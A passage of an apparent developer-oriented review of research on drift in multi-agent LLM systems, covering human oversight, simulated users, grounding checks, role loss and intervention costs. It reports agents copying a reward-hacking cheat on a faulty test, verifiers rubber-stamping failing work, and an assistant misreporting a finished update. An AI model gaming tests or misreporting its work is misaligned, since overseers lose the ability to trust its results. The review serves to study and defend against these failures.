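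Visitors also led agents away from their work. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that during an earlier fundraising project, people got agents to make video games, watch cat videos and teach mathematics in Spanish. The organizers had to introduce chat moderation earlier than planned. These interruptions added plenty of variety, but they were themselves a form of drift for agents trying to raise money for charity. A developer should therefore decide who may write to the agents and which messages may change the task.

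### Comments, questions and approvals

A developer can let people comment whenever they like, have the agents ask a person specific questions, or require a person's approval before certain actions. Each option has a fairly clear weakness, though no experiment here compares all three.

*A free comment* is the most flexible, because a person can point out a problem that no agent has noticed. But it only works if someone is watching, and its quality varies the most, as visitors' comments in the AI Village showed.

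*A specific question* takes less of a person's time, and its answer is likely to matter to the task. But the agents have to realize that they need help. The agents in the AI Village asked someone to make a phone call for them, but they kept looking for the mailing list after people had told them the truth about it. A question can also rest on a mistake. If agents ask which of the 93 contacts to invite first, a busy person might answer "the journalists." The form should always let the person reply that the question is based on an error.

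*An approval step* stops the agents until a person has accepted or refused a proposal. Hu and colleagues tested something similar by splitting the two human roles:

| Who wrote the instructions | Who chose between versions | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | AI | 2.88 |
| People | People | 2.70 |
| AI | People | 2.27 |
| AI | AI | 1.68 |

Having people choose between versions recovered a little over half of the benefit, and having them write the instructions for what to do next recovered all of it. The difference between the first two rows could be chance. The instructions people wrote averaged only 18 words.

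The selectors in that experiment only had to compare two pictures. People approving things in everyday work are often less careful. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% doesn't prove inattention, because most of the requests may be harmless. A developer can measure inattention by adding a few clearly wrong proposals and counting how many of them users refuse.

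Experienced users of coding agents are less likely to approve every step, but they interrupt more often. An Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%, according to a summary from CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. Interruptions rise with experience from about 5% of turns to 9%, as Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* notes. The figures suggest that people can supervise by stepping in when something looks wrong, but each user was working with one coding agent, and this would be harder for a person watching several agents talk to each other.

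### Delay and the work of reading

Agents reply much faster than people. On Moltbook, the median wait for a post's first comment was 24 seconds, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). At that pace, agents exchange 25 messages while a person takes ten minutes to answer, and the answer may concern a plan they have already dropped. People take far longer to answer at night, while agents can keep talking, as two Project Vend agents did when they wrote to each other until morning. Developers can make the agents wait for an answer, but this only makes sense when the next step depends on that answer.

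Making human turns rarer doesn't reduce how much a person must read to follow the whole conversation. Suppose agents write 1,000 messages of 200 words each. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs more than 13 hours to read them all, whether they reply ten times or a hundred. Summaries can shorten the reading, and the AI Village's organizers used automatic ones to look for patterns in 60 hours of recordings. But when the agents write the summary, the person sees only the agents' account of the conversation, which may repeat their mistakes. If the agents had summarized their search for the mailing list, they might well have reported good progress on recovering 93 contacts.

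People can also pick up the agents' way of looking at a task. In Shiiku and colleagues' mixed network, people's stories moved partway toward the model's vocabulary, although nobody had told them a model was involved. Knowing that a model is involved may not help, since Youngblood and colleagues cite evidence that people can conform more when they merely believe a partner is an AI.

This influence isn't always harmful. In the word game, people made more varied guesses in mixed groups than in all-human ones. But it is a problem if the person's job is to notice when the agents have drifted. As a simple precaution, the person can read the original request and write down what they would do next before opening the transcript. They should also read a few unedited messages, chosen at random, alongside any summary.

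### Simulated users

A developer could save this labor by having another model play the person, but current evidence doesn't support treating that model as a full replacement. In the word game, a second model provided only a third of the benefit that people did. Hu and colleagues also limited GPT-5's instructions to 10, 20 or 30 words, to match the length of people's, but the pictures still did not improve.

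Simulated people also tend to be too pleasant. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compares the first 15 human comments from each of 120 online discussions with comments that models wrote for the same threads:

| Author of the comments | Positive tone | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.147 | 0.103 |
| Model without a persona | 0.295 | 0.028 |
| Model with a persona | 0.219 | 0.035 |

Giving the model a persona closed about half the gap in tone but less than a tenth of the gap in toxicity. Few developers want more toxic agents, but a simulated user that is warmer than real people is poorly suited to interrupting two agents that have begun to praise each other.

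Models also step in at different moments than people do. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and models watched a student work on brain teasers and could send help. In the standard set-up, people intervened 74% of the time and models 94%. People typically waited until about three quarters of the way through, while models stepped in after about a quarter. Models also gave away the full solution roughly twice as often as people. Ten experienced facilitators showed similar restraint in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), generally preferring not to intervene when asked about excerpts from online discussions.

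Changing the set-up can narrow this gap. Under a second monitoring condition in the brain-teaser study, the models' frequency fell to 0.71 and their timing moved to 0.57, close to the people's 0.79 and 0.63. Developers can therefore make a simulated user speak about as often as a person and at similar moments, which is enough to test whether the software delivers scheduled human turns properly. They still need some conversations with real people to find out whether those turns reduce drift.

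## Checking the conversation against facts, tests and the original brief

A grounding check gives agents information about what is true or what someone asked them to do, which random noise and scripted objections do not. In the experiments so far, debating agents judged factual claims much better when they had access to documents, and agents seemed to lose their roles less often when they had to state them in every message. But in one test, checkers inside a team approved about half of the failing work they judged, and in another, agents often copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. Most of the evidence comes from test questions, programming tasks and short negotiations, not from long, open-ended conversations.

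Suppose two agents are planning an evening event and both believe the library closes at nine, when it closes at six. A higher temperature may change their wording, and a dissenter may get them to argue about the closing time, but neither supplies the right answer. The agents could find it on the library's website.

### Revising without new information

Self-correction without outside feedback is a useful comparison because the agent can reconsider its answer but gets no new facts. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared the first and revised answers of 29 models with downloadable weights. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school word problems), and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning.

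| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their mistakes, but the larger one still lost accuracy because it had far more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. Similarly, a dissenter does more harm in a group that is usually right. Zhang gave 11 models five differently worded instructions to revise their answers, and all five lowered average accuracy on BoolQ. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while more forceful instructions to switch answers led the models to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

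Outside feedback makes correction more reliable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that models improved more steadily when they could consult outside resources than when they revised alone, though possibly with less room for creative reasoning. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) adds that such gains don't show that a model can find its own mistakes. An agent that does well with an outside check may therefore start missing errors again if a developer removes the check.

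### The steps of a check

A check picks out a claim or goal, consults a source outside the conversation, returns the result, and requires the agents to act on it or explain why they won't. The steps look like this for three kinds of check:

| Step | Code | Factual claim | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | "The function handles empty lists" | "The library closes at nine" | The customer agent's latest message |
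| Consult | Run the function on an empty list | Find the library's own website | Read the customer agent's original brief |
| Return | The input, the expected result and the actual one | The relevant passage and its date | The instruction that the message breaks |
| Require | A fix, or a reason to think the test is wrong | A new time for the event | A rewritten message |

If possible, the software should run the check before the other agent reads the message. The mistake then never enters that agent's context, so it can't shape the reply.

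*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of this procedure, called Sauron, for grading the work of personal assistant agents. An investigating agent makes a claim and cites the exact location of the evidence. The software then fetches the evidence, compares exact values itself, and sends claims that need interpretation to a second model, which sees only the claim and the cited passage. This separation should keep the second model from picking up the investigator's assumptions. If the software can't find the source, it rejects the claim and sends the investigator the reason.

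In one example, an assistant replied that it had updated a spending report. The report gave $1,147 as the total spent at Amazon, but the account data the assistant had looked up showed $1,832.48. Nobody could have found the mismatch by reading the reply alone.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each pair having one run with a planted fault and one without. It detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs. Even a 2% false alarm rate can be a nuisance when faults are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 claims were false, a checker with these rates would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 20 true claims. The agents should therefore be able to answer an alarm with evidence instead of having to give in to it.

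### Documents for factual claims

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much documents help two agents debate whether a claim is true. Each agent wrote a search query, received three documents, and decided whether they supported the claim, refuted it, or did not settle it. After reading the other agent's answer, it could write a new query. If the agents had not reached a well-supported agreement after three rounds, a judge model decided.

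The researchers varied which sources the agents could search. Both agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and the figures are averages over four tests with 200 claims each:

| Sources for the two agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.8% |
| Web search for one agent, nothing for the other | 55.1% |
| Wikipedia for one agent, nothing for the other | 61.1% |
| Web search for both | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia for both | 63.3% |
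| Wikipedia for one agent, web search for the other | 71.0% |

Documents helped most when the agents searched different sources. So variety can help a grounding check, but here the variety was in the evidence, not in the agents' habits or wording. Writing new queries in later rounds added at most 2.5 points on any test, so most of the gain came from having documents at all.

These tests favored document checks because two of the four used claims derived from Wikipedia, which was also one of the sources. The agents with documents also had more text to read, so the comparison wasn't at matched budget.

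Some claims are better checked by running code than by reading about it. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers against other papers and, where possible, by running the published code. On 28 papers with code, the rate at which the system wrongly marked claims as supported rose from 6.5% to 8.0% when it didn't run the code. Across the whole set of papers, letting a language model choose the final verdict, instead of applying fixed rules to the evidence, raised the rate more, from 6.8% to 12.4%. Developers should probably use ordinary software to compare claims with the evidence whenever a rule can settle the verdict.

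### Agents that take the other side's role

An agent can also drift from its brief without saying anything false. Some of the customer and seller agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied did this while negotiating over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own goals and tools, and all it saw of the other agent was its messages. The researchers combined 22 customer agents, built from different models and reasoning settings, with three seller agents.

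Role loss affected between 5% and 70% of conversations and was sometimes blatant. One customer agent booked a room and then told the hotel, "We look forward to welcoming you." Another was supposed to buy battery cells but wrote a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each. The customer agent lost its role more often than the seller did. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models to serve customers, so the models have little training in acting as customers.

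The setting made a large difference for some models. GPT-4o lost its role in 58% of car negotiations but 17% of negotiations over industrial supplies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate stayed between 64% and 73% in all three settings. Role loss was less common in conversations between a doctor and a patient, where the roles are easier to tell apart.

On average, role loss began at turn 7.6, so a test that stops after three or four turns would miss much of it. Agents could still reach a deal after one of them had lost its role. In one car negotiation, the seller asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent answered like a salesperson, "I can include the backup camera for you," and offered the whole package for $35,000. The seller accepted, which saved the customer $1,000. Role loss therefore doesn't always hurt the agent's client, but it still makes the agent an unreliable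 negotiator.

More reasoning hardly helped. Models running without a reasoning mode lost their roles in 37.7% of conversations, compared with 32.7% at low reasoning effort and 32.9% at high effort. Stronger prompts had mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost its role at a very high rate even when it was told that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's success.

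The most successful change was to make each agent fill in two fields, one with a short description of its role and one with its message. The software passed only the message to the other agent. The researchers tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, where it cut role loss to about 9%. They left out Gemini 2.5 because it had trouble combining this format with tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates before the change, so the 9% can't be compared directly with the rates for all models.

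The exact rates are also uncertain because they depend on the judge. People who checked a sample rejected about 13% of the cases GPT-4o had flagged in it. Three other judge models flagged 38 to 46% of a sample in which GPT-4o flagged 28%.

A developer could make the role field a stricter check by having the software compare it with the brief. If a customer agent describes itself as a hotel agent, the software can make it rewrite the message before the hotel agent receives it. This would miss an agent that names its role correctly but acts against it, so a judge model should still read some of the messages.

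Reminding the agents of their roles every few turns failed badly. The software added the reminder to the end of the agent's own last message in its conversation history, and the agent began copying it into new messages, where its partner could read it. In one case, a customer agent confirmed a hotel booking as though it worked for the hotel, then added a heading about reasserting its identity and the words "You are a customer agent."

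The reminder's location probably caused much of this trouble, since models tend to imitate their earlier messages. The failure is good evidence against editing an agent's own words, but it provides little evidence about reminders placed elsewhere.

### Reminding agents of the goal

*Drift No More?* reports a test of reminders that restated the goal openly. Three models played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard, in conversations with a service agent. The software reminded them of the goal at turns 4 and 7. The researchers compared each model with GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for a customer that stays on task. They measured divergence with the formula

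D = Σ q(y) × log[q(y) / p(y)]

where q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token *y*, p(y) is GPT-4.1's probability for it, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is 0 if the two models agree exactly.

| Model playing the customer | Divergence without and with reminders | Similarity in meaning to GPT-4.1 | Judge's score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 0.573 → 0.556 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
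| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 0.538 → 0.532 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 0.506 → 0.516 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

The reminders seem to have helped, but the size of the benefit is unclear. Divergence fell by 6 to 12%, and similarity fell slightly for two of the three models. The judge's scores rose much more, by 16 to 27%. But the judge also read the goal, so it may have given customers higher scores for repeating the goal's wording. All three models are small or old by late 2026 standards.

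The paper also argues that reminders lower the level at which drift settles, based on how divergence changes from one turn to the next. In a separate writing task, the estimated level fell for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. These estimates come from fitting a line, change = a + bD, where D is divergence and a negative slope *b* is interpreted as a force pulling the conversation back. But several slopes were close to −1, as they would be if divergence varied at random around a fixed average, so the fits can't show that a reminder has a lasting effect.

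Sometimes the original brief is out of date. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) reports tests in which a simulated user changed the requirements during the conversation. The agent, running on Qwen3.5-122B, scored 0.720 when the user restated the final requirements at the end and 0.594 when nobody did. It scored 0.697 when the requirements had never changed. In these conversations, restating the final requirements seems to have reversed the drop in score caused by changing them. For agents on a long project, the software should keep one current version of the brief, record who changed it, and use that version for reminders.

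### Giving someone responsibility for the check

Agents may fail to run a check because each assumes it is another agent's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found signs of this in teams of nine agents running on the same Claude model. A manager divided a programming task into eight parts, one for each coder. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

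The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home cost $500 each, which brought the average to $1,445, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams usually gave up more safety than a single agent did. The gap in the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two other models. The researchers then tried several changes to the teams, and the table shows how much each change raised the safety score, averaged over five models. In the second task, agents built a news recommender, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

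| Compared with the ordinary team | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Named safety lead | +26.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |

Srinivasan and colleagues also had the coders review each other's work, appointed separate reviewers, and made the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A safety lead with authority to change any file did better, especially when the manager also wrote a specification before dividing up the work. Either change alone gave uneven results. For example, the lead made almost no difference to the sepsis program with Claude Opus 4.1.

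The transcripts suggest why a lead can help. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished sepsis program on real data, and less likely to fix the problem if they saw that it missed patients. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for about 76% of the lead's benefit in that task but only 6% of the specification's. The specification probably made the coders more cautious when writing their own parts. These percentages are less certain than the benefits, because the researchers observed the agents' testing and fixing but did not control either.

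A higher safety score doesn't necessarily mean a better program, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case, at $4,000 per person. The results show that clear responsibility can move a team's choices closer to those of a single agent, but they don't show that it leads to the right balance between safety and cost. All the results come from Claude models.

### A rejected cheat can still spread

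A check may catch a bad piece of work and still fail to protect the other agents from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or stop and report the faulty test.

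Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the software had labeled as accepted. The cheat had passed a faulty test, and the other agents could then see in the record how to pass it too.

Adding a careful reviewer did not solve this. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. It is hard to say how many were imitating it, because in an earlier experiment 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

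Experiments that changed only the label on the cheat provide stronger evidence. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance and penalized the cheater.

Code rejected for cheating on a test still shows how to pass that test. The obvious fix is to keep it out of the shared record, but Vaid leaves this for later research. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, because agents can't tailor their code to tests they can't see.

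Early, specific warnings greatly reduced cheating. When a cheat had no label, 54 of 84 agents copied it. After an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, only 18 did. In another experiment, cheating fell from 61 of 80 agents without a warning to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note in the record rather than the chat made almost no difference.

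The choice of model can matter more than any of this. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the results don't show how quickly other bad habits spread, such as mutual praise in an open-ended conversation.

### How the check itself can fail

A checker that reads only the transcript may repeat what the agents have said. Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with a judge that saw only the assistant's replies. Sauron scored 0.96 and the judge 0.65 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a checker finds most failures and raises few false alarms. Sauron cost about $298 for 2,586 judgments, compared with $76 for the judge. But access to evidence isn't enough, because a third system that could inspect everything scored only 0.52.

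*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) found a similar weakness in teams with a planner, a worker and a verifier. The verifiers could read the full requirements and the worker's evidence, but they approved 49% of the failing work on which they gave a verdict. They wrongly rejected less than 19% of the work that passed. Some approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the worker's claim that it had finished. In a separate test with one model, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. A developer can measure this problem by planting known mistakes, much as one would test whether a human approver is paying attention.

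A poor test can reject good work as well as approve work that cheats. Models often write their own tests, and they may get the expected answers wrong. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) reports that models repaired their programs less well when given the details of such tests than when told only whether the program had passed. The details of a wrong test can lead a model to look for a bug that doesn't exist.

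A second, independent check can limit the damage from a faulty test. *CP-Agent* (2026) examines 19 cases in which a faulty test rejected a correct program. The agent compared two kinds of tests and investigated when they disagreed, and none of the 19 false alarms turned a success into a failure. Test writers also need to know the rules of the task. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes checks for agents' work. On a test of customer service conversations, the system's agreement score fell from 0.787 to 0.472 when it did not receive the task's unstated rules.

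The wrong source can make agents less accurate than no source. On one of Jeong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini judged 37% of claims correctly on its own but only 24% as a single agent with document search. The researchers attribute the drop to irrelevant and incomplete documents. Agents should therefore be able to say that the evidence is inconclusive, and they should cite the passage they relied on.

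An agent's summary of the brief can also be a poor source to check against. In Kim and colleagues' teams, the planners' messages contained 79% of the key terms from the requirements, but only 24% appeared in what the workers read and wrote with their tools. The workers may have followed some requirements without using the same words, but a checker should still read the original brief.

*Reminders can crowd out the task.* If the agents write 100 tokens per message and the software adds a 300-token reminder each time, three quarters of the transcript will be reminders. An agent with a short memory could then lose facts it needs. The software can avoid this by replacing the old reminder instead of adding another.

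A checker can also give its own goal too much weight. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a verifier that accepted only answers beyond doubt, which worked against the team's overall goal. The agents would then work to satisfy the checker, which is itself a form of drift. Each check should have a retry limit, after which the software passes the dispute to a person or records it as unresolved.

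## When to intervene and how to count the cost

Any remedy, such as a scripted dissenter, can do more harm than good when most conversations are already going well. Intervening only after a warning sign should limit this harm, but so far it has shown little advantage over simpler schedules. Only one of the timing experiments used open-ended conversation between two models. The others used test questions or agents working alone.

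### Repairs and harm

Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations drift, and that a remedy repairs 60% of the drifting ones but derails 10% of the healthy ones. A developer could treat every conversation or only the 20 that a detector flags, of which 8 are drifting:

| Policy | Drifting conversations treated | Healthy ones treated | Repaired | Harmed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all 100 | 10 | 90 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
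| Treat the flagged 20 | 8 | 12 | 4.8 | 1.2 | +3.6 |

The second policy misses two drifting conversations but leaves 78 healthy ones alone.

As with a dissenter, intervening has to repair more conversations than it disrupts. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a threshold for the failure rate. If *p* is the share of conversations that would fail without help, *r* the chance of repairing one of them and *d* the chance of disrupting a good one, intervening helps only if *p* is above d/(r + d). In the example, *r* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Only 10% of all the conversations are drifting, so intervening in every one would do more harm than good. Intervening only in the flagged conversations would help, because 40% of them are drifting.

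Real detectors can be much worse than the hypothetical one in the example. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to detect debates whose answers were getting worse. It caught 57% of them, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. With the repair and harm rates from the example, intervening after 100 such alarms would, on average, repair 9 debates and harm 8.5.

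### Three schedules

An always-on remedy, such as a second model family or a higher temperature, needs no detector, but it affects every turn, even in healthy conversations. A fixed schedule, such as a reminder every eight turns, adds a predictable overhead. It also suits turns written by a person, because someone responding to an alarm may reply after the agents have moved on. A triggered remedy acts only after a warning sign, such as three nearly identical messages. Some designs, such as the Catfish Agent, also vary how strongly they intervene.

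*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares fixed and triggered schedules directly. Four models each played a student with symptoms of ADHD, an attention disorder, who told a friend (also a model) about the school day. Every four turns, judge models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. The table shows how much each remedy slowed the decline after turn 8:

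| Text added for the student | Every eight turns | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder of the role | 22% | 27% |
| Full role description | 35% | 38% |
| Instruction naming what had changed | not tested | 87% |

The small differences between the two schedules could easily be due to chance. The triggered schedule also didn't save work, since it typically added four or five reminders or role descriptions, compared with three on the fixed schedule. The content of the message mattered much more than its timing. However, the 87% is probably too optimistic, because the model that wrote the specific instructions saw scores for the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated. That model may have taught the student to do well on the questionnaire.

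The effects also faded quickly. The software removed each added message after the student had replied to it once. When the software added the full role description on a fixed schedule, the rating rose by an average of 0.8 points in the four-turn periods with a message and fell by an average of 5.2 in those without. The second figure includes the drop before the first message. None of the remedies stopped the decline.

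Vasudev and colleagues tested more schedules on single agents answering questions that required several steps of research. A small critic model predicted whether a run would fail. When the software intervened, it undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| When the software intervened | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random half of the steps | 41.7% |
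| At random, as often as the critic would | 49.0% |
| After a warning from the critic | 51.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| After a warning, with a stricter threshold | 54.0% |

Every intervention schedule did worse than leaving the agent alone. The critic was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones, but intervening on its warnings was only two points better than intervening equally often at random. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded right away. With another model, MiniMax-M2.1, the same critic lowered success by about 26 points.

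Even perfect warnings would have added only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11, but this requires a reliable way to tell which result is better. A second agent might absorb a disruption or make it worse, so the exact figures may not carry over to conversations.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* on 50 to 100 tasks before using a remedy. In their pilot on simulated household tasks, agents failed 89% of the time, and the estimated threshold was 82%. The rule therefore predicted a small benefit, and the best result in the full test was a gain of 2.8 points. But the estimate that interventions disrupted 56% of successful runs is probably based on only about 16 such runs, so a pilot of this size gives only a rough answer.

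### Predicting which agents will conform

A more selective approach is to intervene only on the agents likely to give in to the others. Hao, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) with five copies of GPT-4o answering questions from MMLU-Pro. When the copies disagreed, each answered again in two separate runs, once without information about the others and once after seeing their answers.

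Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues therefore counted a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. Agents switched in 29% of the cases where they had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. Of these 960 switches, 295 went from right to wrong and 349 from wrong to right.

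The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict harmful conformity among agents that had started with the right answer and kept it when reconsidering. Given one harmful and one harmless case, the model ranked the harmful one as riskier 78% of the time. The useful clues were how many other agents shared the agent's answer and how many backed the most popular wrong one. Clues such as the agent's confidence and the length of its reasoning, used on their own, predicted harmful conformity no better than chance.

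The remedy was an added instruction to re-evaluate the question independently and switch answers only for "a concrete reason". In the 20% of cases with the highest predicted risk, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%, and harmful conformity fell from 52.7% to 39.1%. The instruction had no significant benefit in a random 20% of cases or in the 20% with the lowest predicted risk.

This result looks better than it is, because every agent in the test started with the right answer. Discouraging them from switching answers can hardly lower their accuracy. In real use, the developer doesn't know which agents are right.

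Hao and colleagues also tested a version that used only information available after the first answers. It ranked all 5,200 cases by how likely the agent was to switch and added the instruction for the top fifth. Among those, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +2.0), so there was no detectable benefit. Many of the agents most likely to switch need correcting, and identifying them requires evidence about the answer itself, such as a test result.

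### Stopping early

Ending a discussion sooner saves money and leaves less time for drift. In Becker and colleagues' debates, the agents nearly always reached a first agreement within two turns, and continuing to seven turns lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by an average of 4.65 points. The loss shrank to 2.59 points when the judge flagged a turn and the software regenerated it, but stopping after the first turn would have avoided all of it. Some debates improved with more turns, so always stopping early loses a few corrections.

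An adaptive rule tries to stop each debate at the right time. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, has a judge score the agents' agreement from 0 to 1 after every round. The software then adds up

Λ = Σ log[f₁(s) / f₀(s)]

where *s* is the score, f₁(s) is how common that score is in debates that are ready to stop, and f₀(s) is how common it is in debates that are not. With target error rates of 5%, the debate ends once Λ goes above 2.94 or below −2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate after one round, while a score near 0.55 adds almost nothing, so the debate continues.

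The rule worked on GSM8K but failed on MMLU. On GSM8K, debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ended after an average of 1.01 rounds. They used about 4 model calls instead of the 15 in a five-round debate, and accuracy was 97% instead of 99%. Four calls cover one answer from each agent and one call to a judge, so this was hardly more than a vote with a judge. On MMLU, almost every debate ran to the limit of eight rounds, and the cost doubled without a clear gain in accuracy. The agreement scores there did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

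A short fixed limit on debate length may do just as well. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) reports that short debates were about as accurate as longer or adaptive ones and used far fewer tokens. Another rule that takes little compute, from *HCP-MAD*, stops a pair of agents when they agree or keep swapping answers. If they keep swapping, it passes the question to another stage.

If a wrong answer would have serious consequences, agreement between the agents is a weak reason to stop the debate. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) proposes comparing the debate with similar past debates whose outcomes are known. The system acts only when a cautious estimate of its accuracy is high enough. This reliability guarantee depends on the past debates being comparable.

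### Counting tokens

Added messages cost more than their own length, because agents reread them later. If each of *n* messages has *L* tokens and its author first reads everything before it, the total input is

L × n(n − 1)/2.

If agents reread the whole conversation before writing each message, thirty messages of 200 tokens require 87,000 input tokens. If a dissenter adds six messages of the same length, the total rises to 126,000, about 45% more, although the agents write only 20% more text.

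Caching and a shorter memory both reduce this cost. With caching, the provider reuses its processing of text that the model has already read and charges less for it. The table assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the usual price and converts the total into full-price tokens:

| How agents read the conversation | 30 messages | 36 messages | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, no caching | 87,000 | 126,000 | 45% |
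| Full transcript, with caching | 13,920 | 18,900 | 36% |
| Last ten messages only, no caching | 49,000 | 61,000 | 24% |

Actual savings may be smaller. A cache usually works only up to the first change in the text, so editing or deleting an old message makes everything after it cost full price again. Models from different families can't share a cache, and neither can agents whose contexts start with different instructions. The shorter memory also drops the dissenter's objection after ten messages.

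Monitoring can use more tokens than the remedy. A judge that rereads the whole transcript after each of the 30 messages would need 93,000 input tokens, while the dissenter added 39,000. Reading only the latest four messages, after every fourth message, would reduce the judge's total to 5,600.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so shorter replies also save money. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026), pruning the debate saved little on its own, and the researchers also cut off long replies in the first two rounds. The most useful figure for a developer is the total cost per successful result, including judges and retries. Full discussion did poorly by that standard in Hao and colleagues' experiment. It used 7,019 tokens per question, while agents that reconsidered alone used 4,469, and both reached 77.35% accuracy.

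### Combining remedies

Combining two remedies can help if they address different weaknesses. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a trained model that decides when a debate should stop and chooses the final answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on each of the five tests was 0 to 5.2 points higher with both functions than with the better one alone.

Adding steps can also make a system worse. In *POIROT* (2026), agents tried to work out why their team had failed. Having each agent assess itself raised accuracy by an average of 8.6 points. Sharing those assessments then lowered it by 12.9, and letting agents question each other recovered only 0.4. The full procedure was never significantly better than self-assessment alone, and on average it was worse than using none of the steps.

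*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) concludes that adding a checker to a mixed team is worthwhile only if the checker is better at planning than the model whose plans it checks. When GPT-5.4 planned the work, having it check its own plans left accuracy at about 80%, while having GLM-5.1, a weaker planner, check them lowered accuracy by 5.1 points.

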